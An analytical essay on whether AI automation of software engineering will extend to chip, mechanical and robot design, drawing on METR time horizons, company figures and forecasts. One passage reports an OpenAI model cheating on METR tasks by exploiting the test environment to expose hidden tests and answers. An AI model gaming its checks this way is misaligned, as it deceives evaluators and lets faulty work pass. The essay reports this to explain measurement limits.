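# From automated software engineering to automated hardware and robot design

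## What the chain of steps claims

Automated hardware and robot design means using AI systems to do the engineering that comes before manufacturing, such as choosing the circuits of a chip, the shape of a bracket, or the number of joints in a robot arm. Engineers have used computers for parts of this work for decades, mostly for calculation and drawing. AI systems built on language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text) now write much of the software at the companies that develop them. Some forecasters think such systems will also come to design chips, then mechanical parts, then whole robots, and that the better hardware will help produce better AI.

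The first part of this claim has wide support among AI researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They report that many in the field expect AI to outdo every earlier technological revolution because they expect it to automate AI research itself. This automation was still incomplete in August 2026. People still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The extension to hardware has had less scrutiny, as Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, complains in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

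### Good's remark

The British statistician I. J. Good (1959) stated the core of the idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1965) gave the better-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities", such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and he concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

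Good's inference follows almost directly from his definition. A machine that beats people at every intellectual activity also beats them at designing machines, so nobody has to show how it acquired that skill. Today's forecasters start with systems that are strong at one intellectual activity, programming, and must argue that they will become strong at each of the others. Good's remark is also only about design. He offered no blueprint for construction, and he expected the right design for the first such machine to come by successive approximation, through speculation, theory and experiment. His argument doesn't account for the time and equipment that experiments take.

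The philosopher David Chalmers later laid the argument out in steps, so that a critic can see which one to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, has AI of human level arriving, then AI above the human level, then AI far above it, each "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems: a disaster, say, or a lack of inclination, or active prevention. Shortages fit awkwardly into this scheme. Chalmers conceded in a note that a resource limit might count as a defeater or might mean that the capacity was never there. For robots the ambiguity is a large one. If an AI system can specify a robot completely but has no way to get the motors wound, one can say that it has the capacity to make robots and lacks the opportunity, or that it can only draw them. (Good expected his machine by 2000, as Chalmers also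 notes.)

### Design, manufacture and operation

Designing a thing means producing a specification complete enough for someone else to make it. Manufacturing it means turning the specification into objects, in the numbers and at the price users need. Operating it means running, supervising, maintaining and repairing those objects.

Chips show how far design can be from production. Forethought separates "chip technology", all the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them), from "chip production", which runs from mining the raw materials to building and operating the factories. Automating the research and design gives better chips from the same number of factories, while automating production gives more factories. Forethought classes chip technology as "virtual" work but grants that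 hardware researchers have to run their experiments in the physical world. The delay between a design and its product also varies. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately, whereas an improved ASML machine has to be built and installed before it can print anything.

A more modest example comes from *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI could keep itself going without people. Lee recalled going to see Starship's delivery robots six years earlier. The robots, boxes on wheels that bring people lunch at four miles an hour, worked, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a good deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee could not say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of reliability, repair,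 the human labour the robots still need and thin margins. He doubts that the hardware needed a breakthrough.

Forecasters tend to run design, manufacture and operation together. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects fully automated AI research to yield systems that learn new skills from far less data, including the skills of operating robots, mining and making semiconductors. She writes that automating the whole supply chain of AI would then mainly require deploying the systems in enough places and manufacturing enough actuators, the motors and similar parts that move a machine. That work would span several industries. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, is more explicit about what AI systems would have to do to multiply without people: mine high-purity quartz, make wafers from it, etch the chips, construct the buildings and power plants, and continually repair all of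 it. She adds that AI systems might be able to do all of this and still not be doing it, because people had kept some of the work, such as building power plants, for themselves.

### What "automated" means

A company can truthfully report that AI has multiplied its engineers' output and still need every one of them. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra makes this distinction precise with three degrees of automation. They are based on a thought experiment about what would happen to a sector's output if either all the people or all the machines were removed.

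Her example is farming. If farmers gave up their tractors, weeders and tillers and worked like medieval peasants, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. If the farmers vanished and the machines stayed, yields would fall by 100%, since a combine harvester needs someone to operate it. The two losses need not add up to 100%, because people and machines are complements: each makes the other more productive. Suppose one farmer grows 1 tonne by hand and 20 tonnes with a tractor. Output drops by 95% without the tractor and by 100% without the farmer. The tractor raises the farmer's output twentyfold, but that gain doesn't show what the tractor could do alone.

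Write Y(H, M) for a sector's output when its people H and its machines M are both at work. Cotra's degrees are then:

- Adequacy: Y(0, M) > 0. Machines can just manage without people, however badly.
- Parity: Y(0, M) > Y(H, 0). Losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: Y(0, M) > Y(H, M). Removing the people would raise output.

Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner adds nothing to a chess program and can avoid making its play worse only by deferring to it on every move. Farming has not reached adequacy. For AI research, Cotra thinks that coding agents clearly add to productivity, but that without any people they would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She is not confident in this, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might still push the field forward a little over years. Adequacy could also pass unnoticed,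 because no company would hand over its research as soon as agents could barely manage it.

A sector can reach parity and still depend heavily on people. For example, a sector that would lose 80% of its output without people and 85% without its machines has reached parity. Cotra's threshold for "full automation" of AI research is stricter. The leading company would have to be able to fire its whole technical staff and see progress slow by less than 25%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses something close to parity for its "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

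When a chip company announces that AI has made its designers three times as fast, it is reporting Y(H, M) divided by Y(H, 0). Adequacy depends on Y(0, M), which could still be zero.

### The premises

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop in which it writes code, runs tools, reads the results and tries again. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* credits such products, more than the models alone, with making AI useful to programmers.

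A checker is any test, simulator, proof tool or physical trial that shows whether a design works. The loop depends on a checker because an agent can't correct failures it can't detect. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* finds that AI systems are much better at software tasks when the results are easy and cheap to verify.

Simulation computes how a design would behave before anyone makes it. Hardware designers rely on it more than any other check, because an agent can test a thousand simulated brackets for less than the price of one steel bracket. The results are only as accurate as the physics that programmers put into the simulation.

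With these, the chain runs as follows.

1. AI does most software engineering, and does it reliably.
2. That ability carries over to hardware, either because the skill itself transfers or because the training methods that produced it work again on hardware problems.
3. It reaches chip logic, the program-like text that states what a digital chip does in each clock cycle.
4. It reaches chip layout, the placing and wiring of circuits on the silicon, and so whole chips that a factory can make.
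5. It reaches mechanical parts: their shapes, their materials, and the choice of what to buy instead of making.
6. It reaches whole robots that work when someone builds them. This asks more than a set of good parts, since a bigger battery adds weight, the weight calls for stronger motors, and the motors drain the battery.
7. It reaches the robots' controllers, the programs or trained networks that turn sensor readings into motor commands.
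8. People or machines can build, test and repair the designs fast enough that physical trials do not hold everything else up.
9. Each step speeds up the next. Economists have modelled this. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* treats research as a network in which progress in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and derives the condition under which growth keeps accelerating.

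The steps form only a loose chain, because the chip premises do little to support the mechanical ones. A robot's designer can buy chips from a catalogue. The argument depends heavily on premise 2, the carrying over from code to hardware, and the sharpest recent criticism of that kind of inference is Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). Reed argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that code is a special case because the text programmers left behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, the written record consists of descriptions and advice. He compares training on it to learning chess from the commentary without the games. He does not expect simulation to fill the gap, since AI systems confined to a data centre would struggle to judge success at tasks they do not yet understand.

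Reed argues against the idea that automated AI research would quickly yield superintelligence in every field. He accepts that wide use of AI in the economy would supply the missing practice, so his objection is more about how quickly and by what route AI could learn to design machines than about whether it ever can. His objection is also weaker for chip logic than for a gearbox, because engineers write chip logic as text and can test it in simulation. Forethought is much more favorable to the chain but shares part of his worry. It expects chip research to follow software after a delay, because specialists pass their knowledge from master to apprentice, the tasks are more varied, and automatic feedback is harder to get.

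The number of premises also matters. If each of the first eight had a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance that all eight hold would be about 43%.

### AI designs, people build

Many of the consequences that interest forecasters depend on only some of the premises. The weaker conclusion that AI designs chips, machines and robots while people go on making them does not require premise 9, that each step speeds up the next, or premise 7 if people write the controllers. It requires only a mild form of premise 8, that someone builds and tests prototypes at the ordinary pace of workshops, because otherwise nobody will know whether the robots work. In principle, it does not even require the first two premises, since a company could train a system directly for chip design without starting from general programming.

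Someone who cares only about computing power can stop at premise 4, which covers whole chips. Forethought describes a feedback loop of this kind, in which AI improves its own software and chip technology while people still do the physical work. That loop also requires premise 9, but it doesn't require robots.

Cotra and Lee discussed a stage between design by AI and full independence from people. At this stage, AI systems have all the expertise, and unskilled workers with cameras on their heads and instructions in their ears do the physical jobs that robots cannot. Lee, who doubts that AI will be able to do without people for decades, agreed that this could become possible ten years or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. They disagreed about how many workers it would take. Cotra found it plausible that thousands would be enough, alongside millions of robots.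 Lee thought it would take tens of millions, because a robot that does 99% of a job at a mine in Chile still needs a person in Chile for the remaining 1%.

Lee's other doubt concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers have not written down. He imagines every employee of the semiconductor industry disappearing while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks everyone else might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, or that more capable systems will work it out by reading and by trial and error. The doubt is serious for the arrangement with earpieces, where the workers know nothing that the AI does not. It matters less where AI only designs, because the experienced technicians are still at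 their machines, although some of a chip designer's knowledge is unwritten too.

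## How far software engineering has been automated

The first premise of the chain is that AI does most software engineering and does it reliably. At the companies that build the models, it is now close to true that AI does most of the work, at least if "software engineering" means writing the code. AI is reliable only on some tasks, mostly those where mistakes show up quickly and are easy to fix.

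### Time horizons

Arguments about this premise usually start from the time horizon, a measure that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It indicates how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long the model takes. On tasks where it succeeds, the model is typically several times faster than a person.

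METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful human attempts. The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, showing how the model's chance of success falls from near certainty on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

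A 50% success rate is usually an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives such a model a two-hour job therefore mostly needs to know which of these groups the job belongs to, which the model's time horizon doesn't indicate.

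The horizons have grown very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's first paper reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024.

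On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version of its time-horizon chart, with much longer tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes, citing a report by The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

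METR's time horizon estimates for individual models are less certain than the trend across models. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. GPT-5's estimate still rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to more than 3 hours. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may be based on only a few attempts and leaves out the people who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, examines how much this matters. Counting the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave its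 harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

### Readings above 16 hours

METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the task length at which it starts to fail. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the January set, which left very little evidence of where its success rate falls. Its 12-hour estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee points out that nobody could therefore tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

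GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June, caused a different problem. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

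| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The discarded runs included all the data on several informative long tasks, which is why the middle row is so uncertain. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is probably right, but METR had to interpret the measurement using the trend that the measurement is supposed to test.

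The November tasks raise the limit, but the difficulty remains because METR has to find or estimate how long each task takes a person, and few people will spend a month on a test problem.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known software benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct repair should pass. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

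The faulty tests affect about 82 problems (59.4% of 138), or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every problem correctly could in principle score as low as 84%, while a model that had memorized the expected repairs could score higher. Small differences between the top scores are therefore very weak evidence of differences in engineering skill. OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated it "Flawed" in September.

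### Work inside the AI companies

Company records avoid the artificiality of benchmarks but have other problems, mainly that companies choose what to count. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and tools in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This self-reported figure leaves out the work of deciding what code to write and whether to accept it.

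A second measure reflects those decisions more directly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Even by this measure, the share of work Claude led was much smaller than the share of code it wrote.

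OpenAI has published more detail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November 2026 edition, estimates how often agents complete real research tasks without help:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length they could handle at that modest success rate had more than doubled in seven months. The rate also varies widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users, which is software engineering in the ordinary sense. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents need close supervision, because work that looks complete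 can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. In September, Help Net Security reported from OpenAI's earlier figures that more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks had still needed human intervention.

The strongest criticism of the time horizon uses these records. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real work tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's chart using general capability scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

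Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. Its contractors start each task without prior context, like a new hire, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field might be as much as ten times faster. A task that METR counts as ten hours could then take one hour for the person who normally does it. The remaining factor of three or four plausibly reflects the messiness of real work. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

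Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is compatible with the large gains in the table, because agents can get much better at long tasks they usually fail, without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

### Productivity and output

People who use the agents report very large gains. Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The number comes from informal polls and interviews that METR used in an 11-week investigation. METR also estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence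 that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of the team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If a team's output rose in proportion to its size, giving up 40% of the people would break even when the agents made the remaining people about 1.7 times as productive (1 divided by 0.6). That is a large gain for any tool, but far less than 12 times. The comparison is rough because the two companies' staff were answering different questions about different models. Still, a trade-off makes respondents think about the rest of the job, whereas people asked about productivity may think mainly of the parts that have become quick.

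Output outside the AI companies shows a similar shortfall. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Suppose that every release takes a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work, and that AI speeds up only the coding, by a factor of 2.8. Releases would then rise by 30% if coding had originally made up about 36% of the work. This is a simplification, because some of the extra activity may be code that nobody needed. Either way, the work around the code now limits how much software is released, so people and machines are still complements in Cotra's sense.

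### Tasks that are easy and cheap to verify

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has the best explanation of why some demonstrations are so much more impressive than the everyday record. He singles out software tasks that need no new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to verify. As of March 2026, he tentatively put the 50% horizon on these tasks at between a month and several years. That was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, and he thought a gap of well over 100 times was plausible. He thought the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's.

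According to Greenblatt, verification helps at two stages. During training, a company can automatically reward a model for correct results. During a task, the model can write tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat this for days. A bad decision then does little harm, because the next round of tests exposes it. An agent that always notices and recovers from its mistakes has no obvious limit on the length of task it can finish. He thinks this is why time horizons on verifiable tasks have grown faster than exponentially.

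He also describes an intermediate class of tasks that the company can check during training but the agent can't easily check for itself. He thinks performance drops more between the easy tasks and this class than between this class and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, it matters more that an agent has a checker while it works than that it had one in training. A company that wants AI to design hardware would then need to give its agents fast simulators to use as they work, because training them with good simulators wouldn't be enough.

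Greenblatt had AI agents work on two very large software projects, each of which he thought would take people 3 to 30 years in total. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The code was low quality, and the agents tended to declare the work finished too early, so he had to nudge them to continue. On a machine-learning task where the existing solution was well optimised, they made only a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress, mainly because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them.

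The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. Porting suits agents particularly well because the old program shows what the new one has to do. Greenblatt likewise found agents especially good at writing replacements for existing software. He expects them to have more trouble with software that is hard to improve in small steps, such as systems in which many processes run at once, where someone has to understand the whole design before changing a part. He adds that most AI research is also harder for agents, because experiments are expensive or their results take judgement to interpret.

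METR's November update tried some of the harder kind. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There has been some movement, though. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" in designing tests, where a year earlier the grade was "clearly below the bar". (Faisal's account has no model clearing the bar at all.)

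### What a 50% horizon implies about reliability

A product that fails half the time is useless, so the 50% horizon needs converting into something stricter. The simplest conversion assumes that an agent fails at a constant rate throughout a task, much as a car might pick up a nail on any mile of road. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length t without failure is

P(t) = 2^(−t/h).

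With h at 16 hours, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a job that takes two working days, an 80% chance with a 5.2-hour job, and a 99% chance with a 14-minute job.

The measured curve falls faster than this at first. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is 3 hours 6 minutes (Naam, describing METR's chart, gives 4 hours), and its 50% horizon is at or beyond the 16-hour limit. In METR's logistic curve, the odds of success drop by the same factor each time the task length doubles. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1 over about 2.4 halvings of task length. Reaching 99:1 takes almost 8 halvings from 16 hours, so the 99% horizon would be about four minutes.

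| Success rate | Length at a constant failure rate | Length on a logistic curve through the two METR values |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | about 4 minutes |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend. If so, and if the curve kept its shape while the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would take over two years longer than the 50% horizon to reach 16 hours.

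The constant-rate model is wrong because it treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, whereas GPT-5's results split into tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't. OpenAI's figures show the same pattern. At a constant failure rate, agents that complete 46% of 2–4 hour tasks should complete about 21% of tasks twice as long, and 80% of tasks that take around 50 minutes. They complete 35% of the longer tasks, and Naam estimates that they reach 80% only on tasks of 16 minutes. Agents fail some short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, so breaking a big job into small pieces won't by itself make the work reliable.

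Software companies can tolerate this because they can repair a program after releasing it, sometimes within a day and at little cost per copy. A chip's circuits can't be changed after it is made, and a badly shaped gear has to be replaced in every machine that contains it. The benchmarks largely fail to reflect this difference. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too unrealistic to support the conclusions people draw from them, partly because very few of them penalize mistakes, a difference he cites from METR's own paper. His broader claim that the measure is almost uninformative goes too far, given how closely rising horizons have accompanied rising use. But his point about mistakes is hard to answer for hardware, where a single one can ruin a production run.

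What a hardware company needs is a low rate of faults that nobody catches before manufacture. That depends on the checker as well as the agent. Suppose an agent produces a correct design with probability p, the checker passes every correct design, and it also passes a fraction m of the faulty ones. If the agent keeps trying until a design passes, the share of accepted designs that are faulty is

(1 − p)m / (p + (1 − p)m).

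If an agent is right half the time and its checker misses one faulty design in ten, 9% of the accepted designs are faulty. Raising the agent's success rate to 80% cuts this to 2.4%. Leaving the success rate at 50% but improving the checker so that it misses only one faulty design in a hundred cuts it to 1%.

The calculation assumes that m stays constant while the agent works, but GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour gives a reason to doubt this. An agent that looks for weaknesses in its tests will produce more of the faults that the tests miss, and in a chip those faults would be in every copy.

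## Three routes from code to hardware design

Premise 2 of the chain is that AI's skill at programming carries over to hardware. People who accept it have different mechanisms in mind and often don't distinguish between them. The simplest is direct transfer: engineers can write chips, mechanical parts and robot programs as code and check them with software, so an agent that is good at code should be good at these too. Cotra describes a less direct route, in which automated coders speed up AI research and that research produces systems that learn physical engineering from very little data. Agents may also contribute mainly by writing better simulators and design tools, which then help whoever designs the hardware. Any of these routes could fail even if the others worked.

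### What makes a field suit coding agents

Coding agents do best when an engineer can express the design as text, a checker can test it quickly, cheaply and accurately, and there are enough examples to learn from. Ordinary software meets all three conditions unusually well.

Chip design only partly meets the text condition. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026) points out that engineers do the early stages in text, writing specifications, chip code and constraint files. In the later stages, which deal with geometry, language models mostly write scripts for the design tools and read the reports those tools produce. Engineers can design a mechanical part in text by writing a CAD program, which is code that produces the part's geometry when it runs, but many draw their parts instead.

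Many fast checkers pass some designs that don't work or reject some that do. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a literature review, lists a common fault of AI-written chip designs in which the code simulates correctly but then fails synthesis, the step that turns it into logic gates. Youngman and colleagues cite a test in which 44.2% of designs that had passed simulation failed a formal equivalence check. This check uses proof to compare a circuit with a reference design, so it covers cases that nobody thought to simulate.

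### Attempts in a month

The speed of the checker limits how often an agent can learn from a mistake. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes. If an agent tests one design after another and spends no time thinking in between, it gets this far:

| Time per check | Attempts in 30 days | Time for ten corrections in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 21,600 | 20 minutes |
| 12 hours | 60 | 5 days |
| 3 months (a factory run) | one third of an attempt | 2.5 years |

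The times in the left-hand column are only illustrations. Yu and Ren (2026) report a measured time in *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, where agents rewrote a chip-design program and tested each new version on a large set of circuits. A round of tests took two to three hours on 87 machines, which allows 240 to 360 rounds a month. On a single machine, a round would take 7 to 11 days if the work divides evenly, which allows three or four rounds a month.

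Splitting one check across many machines therefore helps a great deal. Testing many designs at once also helps when success depends on chance. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 simultaneous attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. But some faults appear only after an earlier one is fixed, so they have to be corrected one after another, however many machines there are. An agent could instead guess the repairs in advance and test combinations of them. With ten faults and four plausible repairs for each, there would be about a million combinations, which is feasible to test for a small program but far too many to manufacture.

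Running more checks in parallel doesn't correct a checker's errors. Suppose an agent gets a design right once in 10,000 tries, and its checker passes one in every 1,000 faulty designs. One machine running two-minute checks for a month would pass about two good designs and 22 bad ones. Ten machines would pass about 20 good ones and 220 bad ones.

### Direct transfer

Direct transfer works only if all three conditions hold in the new field. In chip design, the supply of examples is the weakest of the three. Hardware code makes up less than 0.1% of public code, according to Youngman and colleagues, largely because companies treat it as valuable property.

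Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRTLSet*, tried to collect as much hardware code as they legally could. Their dataset has about 131,000 modules in Verilog, the most common language for register-transfer-level (RTL) code, the usual form of chip logic. They call it the largest fully open RTL dataset. About 102,000 of the modules came from public Verilog repositories. They also tried to convert C and C++ programs into circuits. They started with 103,000 repositories, and about 12,000 were left after they removed code that can't become hardware. Only about 1,000 of those converted successfully.

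It isn't clear how much a larger dataset of this kind would help. On one standard test, a model trained on the whole dataset solved 9.7 percentage points more problems on the first try than the same model trained on an older set of about 11,000 modules. But Wang and colleagues had also improved the modules' descriptions, so the gain doesn't come from quantity alone.

The examples are also poor. In *VeriLadder*, Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik (2026) examined 26,076 designs from RTLCoder, a dataset written by an early ChatGPT model. Only 60% turned into circuits with any logic. The written instructions were worse. When a second model tried to build each usable design from its instructions alone, it produced an equivalent circuit only 26.1% of the time. A model trained on such pairs learns to connect requests with circuits that don't fit them.

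Rajabi and colleagues also show how agents can fix this. One model rewrites the instructions, and a model from a different company builds a circuit from those instructions alone. A formal checker then compares the new circuit with the original. If they don't match, the checker returns an input that gives different outputs, and the first model tries again. This raised the share of matching circuits to 78.2% and produced 11,247 verified descriptions. The method uses software skill to make up for missing data, but it adds no new circuits, and better descriptions of small exercises can't teach a model how a company organises a processor with billions of transistors.

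The chip designs that could teach a model hardware design are trade secrets, so one alternative is to teach it to use the design tools. In September, Synopsys (2026), one of the three companies that dominate chip-design software, announced GPT-Synopsys, a model it is developing with OpenAI. The model is supposed to run Synopsys's tools, interpret the output and revise the design until an engineer can review it (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI, Synopsys team up to build GPT model for AI-powered chip design*). The two companies have promised not to train it on customers' data, so it could learn a lot about operating the tools but nothing from the chips that customers make with them. So far it is only a plan, since the companies gave no release date (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*).

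Start-ups are trying another route by building training environments and selling them to model developers. Each environment packages a design task with the tools and an automatic score. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a commentary for investors, expects these firms to earn money sooner than those that design chips with AI. It also warns that a model developer and a toolmaker together may still lack the design experience and finished-chip results they need, because these stay inside the chip companies. Youngman and colleagues argue that environments score a model against fixed reference designs or tests, and that models trained this way improve on isolated tasks without getting much better at predicting how a code change will affect the physical chip.

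A chip company can also use its own designs, either by training a model on them privately or by letting an agent read them while it works. The second option looks better to me than to many who worry about training data, because Youngman and colleagues found that gains in the 46 systems they reviewed came mostly from tools and reference material, and less from training. That fits Greenblatt's view that agents benefit most from a checker they can use while working. But this approach favours companies that already have good designs and does little for an AI developer that wants to enter the business.

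Direct transfer would be failing if agents kept improving at software but not at unpublished hardware designs, even with all the tools connected. There is some sign of a gap, as Youngman and colleagues report success rates above 95% on standard tests of small modules and no higher than 34% on tasks closer to production work. They took these figures from earlier papers, so newer models may do better.

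If skill does transfer directly, agents could start designing chips, brackets and robots in any order, because an agent that can write a CAD program doesn't depend on progress in chip design. Progress in each field would depend on how well it meets the conditions, so chip logic would probably come first. The order is stricter within a single chip, because each stage works on the output of the one before. In *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) reviewed 115 agent systems for chip design and stressed that a result that succeeds at one stage may not be usable at the next. For example, a correct circuit can fail in layout because someone attached an outdated file of timing constraints.

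### Automated AI research

Cotra's argument requires agents to automate AI research, that research to find ways of learning from much less data, and those methods to work for physical engineering. It doesn't require hardware to resemble software. In Planned Obsolescence, she expects the resulting systems to need "orders of magnitude less data". She expects research to get that far because, once AI contributes more to AI research than people do, the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands.

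If these systems needed only a hundredth of the data that today's need, the 131,000 open Verilog modules would be as useful as about 13 million are now. If the same saving applied to trial and error, they would learn as much from 60 attempts with a 12-hour check as today's systems do from 6,000. Even the factory run would give the equivalent of 33 attempts a month. Data-efficient learning would weaken the secrecy objection and also ease the problem of slow checkers, which is why the argument is so important to forecasters who expect rapid change.

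It is also the mechanism with the least direct evidence. Agents do much of the coding in AI research, but in Greenblatt's experiments they were poor at generating ideas and choosing among them. Nobody knows whether a research programme inside a data centre can discover how to learn from a handful of physical trials without running some first.

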